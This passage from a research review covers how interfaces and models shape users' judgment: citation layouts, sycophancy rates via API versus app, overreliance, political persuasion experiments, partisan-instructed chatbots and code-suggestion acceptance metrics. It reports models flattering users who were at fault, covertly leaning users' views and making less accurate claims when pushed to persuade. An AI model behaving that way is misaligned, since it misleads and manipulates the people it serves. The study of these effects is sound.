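Other designs keep the text the same and add information beside it. In *Seeing to Think*, He and Liu (2026) had 372 people research a policy question with a chatbot and write an argumentative essay. All the chatbots used the same Perplexity model and showed the same details for each source. Depending on the chatbot, the sources appeared in a list that users had to open, on small cards when users pointed at a citation, at the end of each answer, or in a sidebar next to the sentences they supported.

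Cards made it easier to check a source without interrupting the task. When answers contained many citations, people using the sidebar wrote essays that scored higher on critical thinking and on combining evidence than those of people using the other layouts.

This is evidence that layout can affect the quality of reasoning as well as how people feel about a tool. Layouts and topics were randomly assigned, but the number of citations depended on the conversation, so people who asked more searching questions may have received more citations and also written better essays. An automated system scored the critical thinking, and everyone had to cite at least four sources, which most chatbot users never have to do. The sidebar may do more to help people who already have a reason to read sources than to persuade others to start.

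A display can also show people how much they have borrowed from AI. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* presents an editor in which writers paste any AI text they have consulted, and bars at the side show in real time how closely the draft resembles it. The display is meant to close the gap between how much AI text people use and how much they think they use.

Four students tried the editor, without a comparison group. One tried to lower the bars while writing and found the editor useful for staying mindful of AI use. Another concluded from the bars that they "could rely more on it". That is a sensible response, since the bars have no recommended level, but it shows that telling writers how much they borrow from AI won't necessarily make them borrow less.

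The bars also measure resemblance rather than influence. A writer can lower them by rewording the AI's sentences while keeping its argument, as P15 did in *Reactive Writers* without any display. A writer who had reached the same view independently might see a high score. Showing writers the question "Which of these points did you have before you read the AI's text?" would come closer to measuring influence, but their answers would depend on memory.

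### The same model through an app and a programming interface

An interface includes hidden parts as well as a visible layout. Most people use a model through a company's app, while developers and researchers usually use an *application programming interface* (API), which lets their own software send text to the model. In the app, the company may add hidden instructions, safety filters or memory, or choose which version of the model answers.

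Klem and Peters (2026) compared the two routes in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate its user too much. The researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For 1,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, another model scored whether each answer validated the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's framing.

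A separate test used 1,000 conflicts, each told once by either side. The model counted as sycophantic if it told both people that they were not at fault. Across the four behaviours, the rates of sycophancy were:

| Model | Through the API (%) | In the app (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3 | 60.5 |

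The totals combine different patterns. Gemini and Claude validated the user more often in the app than through the API, while ChatGPT and DeepSeek showed no significant difference. All four softened criticism more often in the app. ChatGPT's largest increase was in accepting the user's framing, which rose by 30 percentage points. DeepSeek told both sides that they were in the right in 82% of conflicts through the API, but in 43% in the app.

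Chance variation between answers can't explain these gaps. The researchers put every question to the apps three times, and 15 of the 16 comparisons led to the same conclusion each time. But a model with the same name may not be the same system in both places. For example, the researchers could not control how much reasoning ChatGPT did before answering. They also could not tell which feature of any app was responsible for the gaps.

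The direction of the difference may also depend on the test. Klem and Peters describe an earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues that used 20-turn conversations and looked for open praise. In that study, GPT-4o was more sycophantic through the API than in ChatGPT (average intensity 1.98 versus 1.66), and GPT-5 was about the same in both.

Klem and Peters used a script to collect all the models' answers, so no user saw either version. The study therefore doesn't measure how the answers affect people's beliefs. People may discount flattery, or they may leave the conversation more certain that they were right. To find out, researchers would have to show people answers from each route and ask them about the conflict before and after.

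Sycophancy also differs from the bias in the autocomplete experiments because it follows the user's own view. An assistant that tells both sides they are right does not pull them towards one answer. Each person's judgment is preserved in the narrow sense that the outcome still depends on the view they started with, but they lose an objection that might have changed their mind for good reasons. An app that made a model less sycophantic could therefore increase the model's influence on users while improving their judgment.

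The result also matters for safety testing. A review that Klem and Peters cite found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies tested models mainly through APIs. For three of the four models here, testing through the API would have underestimated how sycophantic the public product was.

### Which designs have protected judgment

For questions with a right answer, making people think before they accept advice has the best support, though it failed in the psychiatric cases and users often dislike it. For learning, the tutor with safeguards avoided most of the harm that the plain chatbot caused. Neither result shows that these changes make people harder to steer on open questions.

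The most direct evidence on open questions is still the 2026 comparison, in which a fixed list of arguments shifted attitudes less than inline suggestions did. Yamamoto's hints broadened the opinions people wrote, but the study did not test the effect of a lean toward one side. Some simpler measures have worked poorly. General warnings of bias did not reduce the shift in attitudes, and putting wrong advice behind a button barely changed how many people took it.

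Comments attached to the text, similarity displays and warnings beside each suggestion have so far been recommended but not tested for their effect on users' judgment. The same is true of the "thought partners" in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), which are assistants that users set up themselves, for example to point out claims without evidence when the writer pauses. Suggestions appear in a side panel, and the writer can ignore them, use them as inspiration or ask the assistant to make the change.

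Sixteen people used these assistants for a week. They often ignored the suggestions so they could keep their flow. At other times, they used them to find ideas or monitor their own writing. They found the assistants less intrusive when the suggestions did not tell them what to do. Letting users decide in advance when to receive criticism seems a promising way to preserve judgment. But Zhang and colleagues had no comparison group, and their aim was to explore the design, not to measure its effect on opinions.

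One reason for the lack of stronger tests is their size. To find out whether a design protects judgment, researchers have to compare two effects of a lean, which takes four groups: two interfaces, each with an assistant that leans to A and one that leans to B. Suppose the lean has an effect of 20 percentage points through inline suggestions and 10 points through attached comments. If people's choices are split fairly evenly and each group has n members, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is about

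√(4 × 0.25/n) = 1/√n

An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual 5% significance level requires a standard error of about 3.6 points. That takes roughly 780 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,100 in total, compared with 2,582 in the two autocomplete experiments of 2026 combined. Asking for people's opinions beforehand would reduce the number needed, because much of the variation in their final answers comes from what they already thought. Even so, a study with 22 people has almost no chance of detecting that a design halves an assistant's influence on their decisions, though it can detect a large change in how much they paste.

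## Experiments that change the model

Researchers can also keep the interface fixed and change the model behind it. Some have varied the AI's accuracy, others its size, and others its instructions.

### The case that capability matters most

A more capable model gives people more reason to follow it, wherever its output appears. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm a chatbot sounded and how closely it tailored its answers to the user. In every version, 38–44% of participants switched a decision from approval to rejection after talking to it. Of the kinds of trust the study measured, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted whether people followed it, though the link was weak (p = 0.04).

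People also give better models harder work, which they are less able to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a review, describes experienced developers who treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports on questions where the model had low confidence. People who saw its suggestions adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the wrong ones. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they still answered correctly only 29% of the time.

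A more capable model can argue more persuasively for whichever side it favours, in a short comment as well as in a long chat. Users may also be right to follow it, since the analysts who used a coding agent made far fewer serious errors than those who worked without one. If so, a designer who adds a pause or a source link is working against trust that is growing and largely justified.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

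Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, proposed that a more accurate AI could lead to worse decisions. In the paper's mathematical model, a recruiter sees the AI's assessment and works out the chance P that a candidate is good. The recruiter can then investigate, which costs C and always reveals the truth. Investigating is worth it only if

C < P < 1 − C

Suppose C is 0.2. If a weak AI leaves the recruiter 70% sure of a candidate, the recruiter investigates and always makes the right decision. With a better AI that leaves them 85% sure, the recruiter doesn't investigate and gets 15% of such decisions wrong. As in the earlier model of checking, the recruiter saves effort but makes more mistakes, and here those mistakes harm the employer.

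To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each for mathematical ability only. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so each had a known right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work alone or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. The AI was a prediction algorithm, not a language model. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate theirs was, practised with it, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

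Recruiters with the 85% AI followed it more often and spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI. The effect on accuracy was much smaller. In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, Collins (2024) calculates from the paper's regressions that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The difference between the two AI groups was statistically significant only on a second measure, which also counted how confident recruiters were.

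Collins also points out that recruiters with the better AI would have done best by accepting everything it recommended. They scored about 11 percentage points below the AI, so they must have overruled it in at least 11% of cases and done more harm than good. "Falling asleep" is an odd name for this because, although the recruiters put in less effort, they lost accuracy by still interfering too much.

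The instructions also differed in wording, not just in the accuracy figure. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the others read that theirs had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that the wording mattered more than the numbers. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people work less when they believe their AI is better, but weak evidence that their decisions get worse.

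### Later work on the same idea

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly extended the theory or tested related questions, without repeating Dell'Acqua's comparison of better and worse AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives a condition for deferring that allows for human error. A person accepts the AI's answer when

P(AI right) > P(person right) − effort ÷ stakes

Suppose a person would be right 80% of the time and the AI 75%, and avoiding the effort of deciding independently is worth a tenth of the stakes. The threshold for deferring is then 70%, so the person defers to the AI even though it is less accurate than they are. The paper proposes paying people a bonus for deciding independently.

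*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulated many users instead of observing real ones. On hard tasks, a good AI led to less overreliance than a poor one (0.12 versus 0.28 on the simulation's scale) but much more regret (0.44 versus 0.17), which measures the loss from reliance errors. The simulated users had almost stopped relying on themselves. With a poor AI, they lost less by following it because they would also have done badly alone. These figures follow from the simulation's rules, so they show that the idea is coherent, not that people behave this way.

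All these models assume that people weigh up whether checking is worthwhile, and interviews give this some support. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time or when they trusted the AI. But some lapses were not deliberate. One participant did not notice they had stopped paying attention until the AI cited an article that did not exist.

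Greater accuracy does not remove the problem either. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimated how often people rely on confidently worded answers that are wrong by multiplying the reliance rate for such answers, about 65%, by their error rate. The result was nearly 10% even for GPT-4o, the most accurate model tested. A better model makes fewer errors, but part of that gain is lost if people rely on it more.

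Even at the same level of accuracy, the way a model's answer is presented can affect people's judgment. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several kinds of help for people labelling answers as right or wrong. When the model was mistaken, showing its evidence, reasoning and verdict together roughly halved the odds of a correct label, compared with no help. Showing the verdict alone made no statistically significant difference. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show the same overreliance as those who saw them.

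### Nineteen models arguing about politics

These studies concern questions with right answers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) is the largest test of what makes a model influential on open questions. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of it. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

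Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in more than size, including in their *post-training*, the further training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from general text. To isolate the effect of scale, the researchers gave the same post-training, on 100,000 ordinary conversations, to open models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They measured scale by the amount of computation used in the original training. They also tested commercial models, whose post-training differs between companies and is secret.

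The table gives the extra persuasion, in points on the 100-point scale, from each change:

| Change | What it varies | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computation, same post-training | Scale | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | Developer's post-training | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of 12 or more replies, open models | Post-training for persuasion | 2.3 |
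| Choosing the most persuasive of 12 or more replies, commercial models | Post-training for persuasion | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | Instructions | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | Personalisation | 0.4 |
| Chatting with the model instead of reading a 200-word message from it | Interface | 2.9 to 3.6 |

The researchers trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict how far each candidate reply would shift the listener's opinion, then used it to choose the most persuasive one. This raised the effect of a small 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training open models to imitate the most successful conversations had no clear effect.

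Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that post-training and instructions are likely to matter more than scale in the near future. That conclusion depends on measuring the effect of scale per tenfold increase in computation. Among the models with uniform post-training, the largest used about 5,000 times as much computation as the smallest, or 3.7 tenfold increases. At 1.8 points per tenfold increase, scale would account for a difference of nearly 7 points between them, more than any other effect in the table. But the researchers found no reliable relationship between scale and persuasion among the commercial models.

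Capability also depends on more than scale. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o may have made it better at many tasks, including argument. The study therefore separates the effects of scale and post-training more cleanly than it isolates the effect of capability.

The interface result is easy to overlook because the researchers compared a chat with a written message mainly to check that conversation was worth studying. With the same model arguing for the same side, replacing the message with a chat increased persuasion as much as multiplying the computation by about 40 to 100. But the chat lasted nine minutes on average and contained more material, so the gain does not come from the back-and-forth alone.

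### More claims, less accuracy

The models that made the most factual claims were the most persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues counted 466,769 claims and had an AI with web search check them, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The AI rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not.

Among the models with uniform post-training, larger ones were more accurate. But several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing the most persuasive replies also slightly lowered accuracy in the open models.

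Telling a large model to invent information made its claims less accurate but no more persuasive, so false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. A more likely explanation is that a model asked for more facts runs out of good ones.

This weakens part of the case for capability. People may judge a model's competence by how knowledgeable it seems, and a long list of statistics can make it seem knowledgeable even when the statistics are wrong. Users who trusted the model more for that reason would be following a model that had become less reliable.

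### Different models in the same chat window

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven commercial models in the same chat interface, in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models argued about the minimum wage and about university fees for illegal immigrants. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded 16.7% of participants on the minimum wage and Grok 4 persuaded 10.7%, compared with a group that had no persuasive chat. Claude models came first and Grok last in almost every comparison.

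General capability does not obviously explain the models' order. Grok 4 had scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, yet it persuaded the fewest people. The effect of the instructions also depended on the model. Asking for facts and evidence raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17 to 20 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. A result about a prompt or a model may therefore hold only for the combination tested.

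Chen and colleagues nonetheless attribute the growth in persuasive power to recent gains in capability. Their best evidence is that every model they compared with campaign advertisements was more persuasive, whereas Claude 3.5 had done no better than the advertisements in an earlier, similar study. This interpretation is sensible, but the advertisements were 30- to 60-second videos and the chats typically ran to seven turns.

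A later study shows how much a capable model depends on the channel it works through. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them.

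The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost 4.2 points. It no longer had an advantage over champion debaters who had received extra coaching, the best-prepared people in the comparison, but it was still as persuasive as they were. Speed and length are partly features of the interface, since they determine how the output reaches the reader.

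The same study is one of the few to measure how long such shifts last. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and that remaining effect could be due to chance. A month after the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. One conversation therefore has a small lasting effect, and an assistant's long-term influence probably depends on how often it argues for the same side.

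### Chat models with a partisan lean

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studied people asking a chatbot for information or feedback, which is closer to ordinary use than these persuasion experiments. The 299 participants, all American Democrats or Republicans, each used either a neutral version of GPT-3.5 or one with hidden instructions to answer as a liberal or a conservative.

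In one task, participants gave their opinion on two little-known topics before and after at least three exchanges with the chatbot. One was a topic conservatives tend to support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and the other was one liberals tend to support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. Most participants began by asking what the topic was.

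Compared with the neutral chatbot, the conservative one made Democrats more favourable to the conservative topics, and the liberal one made them less favourable. Combining the two coefficients gives Democrats about six times the odds of a more conservative shift with the conservative chatbot as with the liberal one. The ratio was smaller for Republicans, about 2.7, perhaps because many already supported the conservative position. On the liberal topics, the neutral chatbot also moved people in a liberal direction, and the liberal chatbot moved them no further.

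In the other task, participants acted as mayor and divided a budget among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They then received the chatbot's feedback and could revise their plan. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

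The three chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques but stressed different considerations. The conservative one talked about safety and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one about fairness and vulnerable residents. Such arguments are hard to dismiss as false because the points they make are reasonable, even though they omit others that are too.

About 54% of participants who used a biased chatbot recognised that it was biased, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that this protected them. However, the groups were small, and recognition was not randomly assigned. Some people may have noticed the bias because their chatbot pushed especially hard, which would hide any protection that noticing gave.

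The researchers are more hopeful about knowledge of AI, and recommend educating users. Their evidence is weak. Participants rated their own knowledge, and only one of about a dozen comparisons, Democrats judging the conservative topics, showed a clearly smaller effect in people who said they knew more than average. One result in a dozen could easily be chance. People who know about AI may also know more about politics, which could explain the smaller effect.

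### Lean is neither design nor capability

Fisher and colleagues used one model in one chat window and changed only its hidden instructions. Their experiment shows the influence of *configuration*, meaning the instructions and settings a company chooses for a model it already has. A company could shift its users' answers this way without improving the model or redesigning the screen. The experiment cannot show whether a better model or a different layout would have more influence.

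An assistant's lean toward one side of an issue comes from its training and instructions, so a debate about interface design versus model capability can overlook it. Design and capability may determine how strongly a lean affects people. But a highly capable model that presented both sides equally well would not push users toward either one, even through the most intrusive autocomplete, although they might still stop thinking for themselves.

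Post-training for persuasion is harder to classify. It makes a model more capable, but only at one narrow task. The small model that caught up with GPT-4o shows that a developer can increase a model's influence without making it much better at anything else, so tests of general ability would give little warning of the increase.

### Why three generations of co-writing models are not a test

Jakesch and colleagues used GPT-3 in their 2023 autocomplete experiment, and the two 2026 experiments used GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4, so together they might seem to test the effect of model capability.

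But the topics, surveys and suggestions changed too. *When Stereotypes GTG* cites evidence that longer suggestions may have more influence on the opinions writers express, so even a change in length could matter. The experiment that measured attitudes weeks beforehand and included warnings used GPT-4. A newer model may also follow a hidden instruction more consistently, in which case writers would see a stronger slant as well as better arguments. None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to different model generations.

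A controlled test would give people the same topic, instructions and survey, and randomly assign the model, the interface and the favoured side. Two of each would make eight groups. Detecting a 10-point difference between the models in the interface's effect would take about 1,570 people per group, or about 12,500 in total, by the same calculation as for the four-group test of two interfaces. That is five times as many people as took part in the 2026 autocomplete experiments, but a sixth of the number who argued about politics with the 19 models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study.

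## Acceptance rates for code and text suggestions

Companies that run AI coding and writing tools collect large amounts of data on their use. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the code editor Cursor handles more than 400 million requests a day for its Tab suggestions. Companies often summarise this data with the *acceptance rate*, the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown. The rate is easy to collect, but what we can learn from it about users' judgment depends on what counts as shown, what counts as accepted, and what users would have written anyway.

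### Ways of counting

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, tracked GitHub Copilot's suggestions to about 2,000 programmers over four weeks. For the average programmer, Copilot identified 13,085 moments when a suggestion might be appropriate and displayed 1,872 suggestions. The programmer accepted 504 of these, or 27%. Ten minutes later, 241 were still in the code unchanged, and 382 were unchanged or only lightly edited. The *persistence rate*, the share of accepted suggestions still present after a set time, was just under half for unchanged suggestions and about three-quarters when lightly edited ones were included.

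Some companies calculate acceptance rates without the suggestions that users had no time to read. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2024) describes CodeCompose, an internal tool at Meta, and counts only suggestions that stayed on the screen for at least 750 milliseconds. Such a minimum raises the rate. Suppose a developer sees 1,000 suggestions and accepts 200, while 300 others vanish at once because the developer keeps typing. The acceptance rate is 20% for all suggestions but 29% for those that stayed. Murali and colleagues also measured the share of all typed characters that came from accepted suggestions.

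*Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition of acceptance. Lightspeed writes scripts for Ansible, a system that automates computer management. Users accepted 40,938 of 62,099 suggestions, or 65.9%, but then deleted 7,436 of them, rewrote at least half of each of another 2,713, and changed the central command in 306 more. Excluding all of these, the "strong acceptance rate" was 49.1%.

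Customers have published figures too. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) covers a business-data company with about 400 developers. *Harnessing the Potential of Gen-AI Coding Assistants in Public Sector Software Development* (Ng, Fauzi and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial with 70 developers in Singapore. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) gives more recent rates from a plugin tested at a Russian university, and *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) gives others from the editor company JetBrains.

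Only the last two rows of the table date from 2025 or later. The others describe tools whose models are now several generations old.

| Tool and period | Suggestions counted | Acceptance rate | Other measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, early 2022 | All shown | 27% | Just under half of accepted suggestions unchanged after 10 minutes | Ziegler and colleagues |
| Google's internal completion, by 2024 | Single-line and multi-line, separately | 25% and 34% | 3% of code | Sahoo and colleagues; Murali and colleagues |
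| CodeCompose at Meta, spring 2023 | Shown for at least 750 milliseconds | 22% | 8% of typed characters | Murali and colleagues |
| Ansible Lightspeed, April 2023 to May 2024 | All those for returning users | 65.9% | 49.1% strong acceptance | Sahoo and colleagues |
| Copilot in Singapore, October 2023 to January 2024 | All from the trial | 22% | From 5% for Java to 30% for Terraform | Ng and colleagues |
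| Copilot at ZoomInfo, November to December 2024 | All shown | 33% | 20% of suggested lines | Bakal and colleagues |
| University plugin, published 2025 | All requests sent to the model | 18.4% | 34.2% after filtering | Al Awad and colleagues |
| JetBrains editors, published 2026 | All shown | 31% | 31% of generated suggestions shown | de Moor and colleagues |

These rates are a poor basis for ranking the tools. Lightspeed's is high partly because users first describe the task and press Enter, so they have more or less asked for the suggestion. Google's tool had a higher acceptance rate than Meta's but supplied a smaller share of the code. At JetBrains, most generated suggestions are never shown, usually because the developer has typed something else in the meantime. If the rate were calculated from all generated suggestions, it would be about 10% instead of 31%.

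### Has the rate risen with better models?

Models became much better at programming between 2022 and 2026, but Copilot's acceptance rate at the start of that period (27%) is close to JetBrains' rate at the end (31%). This comparison is weak because the tools and users differ. Still, acceptance rates could reasonably stay flat as models improve, because companies can use better models to attempt longer or harder suggestions, and developers may come to expect more.

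*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company. Accepted suggestions tended to come from older versions of the editor, even though the company said that newer versions generally came with newer models. Perhaps the developers who update first are harder to please. A developer's past acceptance rate was also one of the best predictors of whether they would accept the next suggestion, so a tool's acceptance rate depends heavily on who uses it.

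In *The Pulse*, Gergely reports that more expensive models have higher acceptance rates in Cursor, which seems to suggest that acceptance depends on capability. But the evidence is the cost per accepted line, not the share of lines accepted. Claude Opus 4.7 cost about twice as much per request as GPT-5.5 and the same per accepted line, so each request led to about twice as many accepted lines. Opus may simply have written more lines per request, with developers accepting the same share of them. Developers also choose which model to use for each job, so the difference could partly reflect the jobs.

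Companies rarely change the model without changing other parts of the product. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023) attributes a 6% relative rise in the acceptance rate (for example, from 27% to just under 29%) to a new model and a new filter together. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

### Email suggestions

Acceptance rates for Gmail's two writing aids also depend on what is counted. Smart Reply offers up to three short, complete replies below a message, while Smart Compose continues the sentence that the user is typing. Suppose Smart Reply offers three replies to each of 100 messages, and people use one of them 12 times. The rate is 12% per message but only 4% per suggestion. The per-suggestion rate cannot exceed 33%, because people use at most one of the three replies to each message. Smart Compose has no such ceiling, so comparing the two rates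 is a poor way to judge which aid people find more useful.

The content of the three suggested replies matters more for users' judgment than how often users accept them. If a colleague proposes a meeting and all three replies say yes, the user's choice among them doesn't show whether the user would otherwise have declined.

Acceptance rates in writing experiments depend just as much on the set-up. Liu and colleagues required people to request phrases, while participants in the 2023 social media experiment saw suggestions without asking for them.

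### Why companies track the rate

Programmers' productivity is hard to measure, and *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) finds no consensus on a standard metric for AI tools. The acceptance rate is used as a substitute. GitHub (2024) advised customers with custom models to track how much the models were improving by their acceptance rate. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) goes further, describing Copilot's average rate of 30% as "representing real productivity gains".

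The main support for this is a study by Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub. They emailed a survey to 17,420 people using a free preview of Copilot and matched 2,047 responses to usage records. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". Of all the usage measures, acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with the average answer, at 0.24, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation in answers (0.24 squared).

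The share of accepted suggestions that survived unchanged for ten minutes did not correlate with perceived productivity. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a rough template can be as useful as a perfect line that only saves some typing. That is plausible, but people who like the tool may also accept more suggestions and give more favourable answers. Developers can also misjudge their productivity, like the experienced developers who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

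Acceptance rates also change when the tool stays the same. American Copilot users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. Part of the reason seems to be that different people program at weekends, as users who rarely programmed then accepted fewer suggestions when they did. A company that compared a weekday test with a weekend test could mistake the higher weekend rate for an improvement in the model.

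Fewer than 1% of Meta's engineers turned CodeCompose off, which was another sign of approval. But Meta had switched it on for everyone by default, and one delighted developer had not known it existed until it "popped up" and wrote the code. The low figure may therefore partly reflect inattention.

### Raising the rate by hiding suggestions

A company can raise the acceptance rate without improving a single suggestion. Suppose a tool shows 1,000 suggestions and users accept 250, a rate of 25%. The company then adds a filter that hides the 400 least promising ones, of which users would have accepted 30. Users now accept 220 of 600:

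220 ÷ 600 ≈ 37%

The rate has risen by almost half, with the same model and 12% fewer accepted suggestions.

In randomised tests at JetBrains, de Moor and colleagues got much the same result when they gave some users a filter that hid suggestions users were unlikely to accept. The acceptance rate rose by a relative 47% for Java, 33% for Python and 48% for Kotlin. The share of code that came from suggestions fell by 10 to 14%, but with only 157 to 278 users per language, these falls could be due to chance. Users also dismissed fewer suggestions, so they probably benefited from fewer distractions, although the drop in dismissals was statistically significant only for Java.

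A larger test, with about 3,500 Kotlin users, added a second program that decided whether to request a suggestion. It blocked around 20% of requests, but the number of generated suggestions per user fell by only 14%. De Moor and colleagues think users changed how they worked, which created new occasions for suggestions. A filter that performs well on old logs may therefore perform differently once people respond to it.

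Al Awad and colleagues built a filter that used behaviour such as typing speed, pauses, use of the undo command and recent acceptances, but not the code itself, to predict whether a user would accept a suggestion. Before they introduced it, users accepted 427 of 2,319 suggestions (18.4%). Afterwards, the filter blocked 768 of 2,190 requests, and users accepted 486 of the remaining 1,422 (34.2%).

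Filtering alone cannot explain a rise that large. In a test on earlier data, the filter blocked 41.6% of the suggestions that users had rejected and 3.5% of those they had accepted. Applied to a starting rate of 18.4%, this gives

(0.184 × 0.965) ÷ (0.184 × 0.965 + 0.816 × 0.584) ≈ 27%

Blocking 35% of requests would have raised the acceptance rate only to about 28%, even if none of the blocked requests would have led to an acceptance. The *number* of acceptances also rose, which hiding suggestions cannot directly cause. People may have paid more attention to suggestions when they saw fewer. But the study compared two periods without random assignment, and only nine people used the plugin regularly, so they may instead have got used to it or moved on to easier work.

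The filter tended to allow suggestions when developers typed slowly or paused, and to block them during fast, steady typing. This seems to suit a code editor, but in a writing tool a pause may mean that the writer has not yet decided what to say. Participants in *Reactive Writers* often took up suggestions while they were still planning a sentence. Showing suggestions when people are most likely to accept them could therefore also mean showing them when people are easiest to influence. Nobody seems to have tested this.

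### Training a model for acceptance

Cursor trained the suggestion model itself on users' decisions instead of adding a filter. It used *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model towards actions that receive higher scores. Cursor releases a version of the model, records which suggestions users accept, updates the model and releases it again. One round of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

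Jackson and colleagues explain the scoring with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average score for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real scoring also accounts for a suggestion's length and for jumps to other places in the code.

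The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. If the old rate was 25%, for every 1,000 suggestions the old model made, 750 were not accepted, compared with about 540 of the new model's 790. This helps anyone who finds suggestions distracting, but the higher rate does not mean that more of the model's code ended up in people's programs.

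GitHub has published similar figures for its "next edit suggestions", which propose changes to existing code. Each row of the table compares a 2025 release with the version it replaced. The last column multiplies the two changes, assuming the number of occasions for a suggestion stayed the same.

| Release | Share of occasions with a suggestion | Acceptance rate | Number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
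| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | No change |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The November release had the highest acceptance rate but the fewest accepted suggestions, while the April release had the lowest rate and the most accepted suggestions. GitHub had deliberately made the model suggest less often after some developers complained of too many suggestions, although others asked for more.

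Training a model for acceptance can also change what it suggests. GitHub says in *The road to better completions* that it optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also tracks how many accepted characters stay in the code. That target can favour length instead. An early version of the new training produced overlong suggestions padded with comments, and GitHub had to add a penalty for them.

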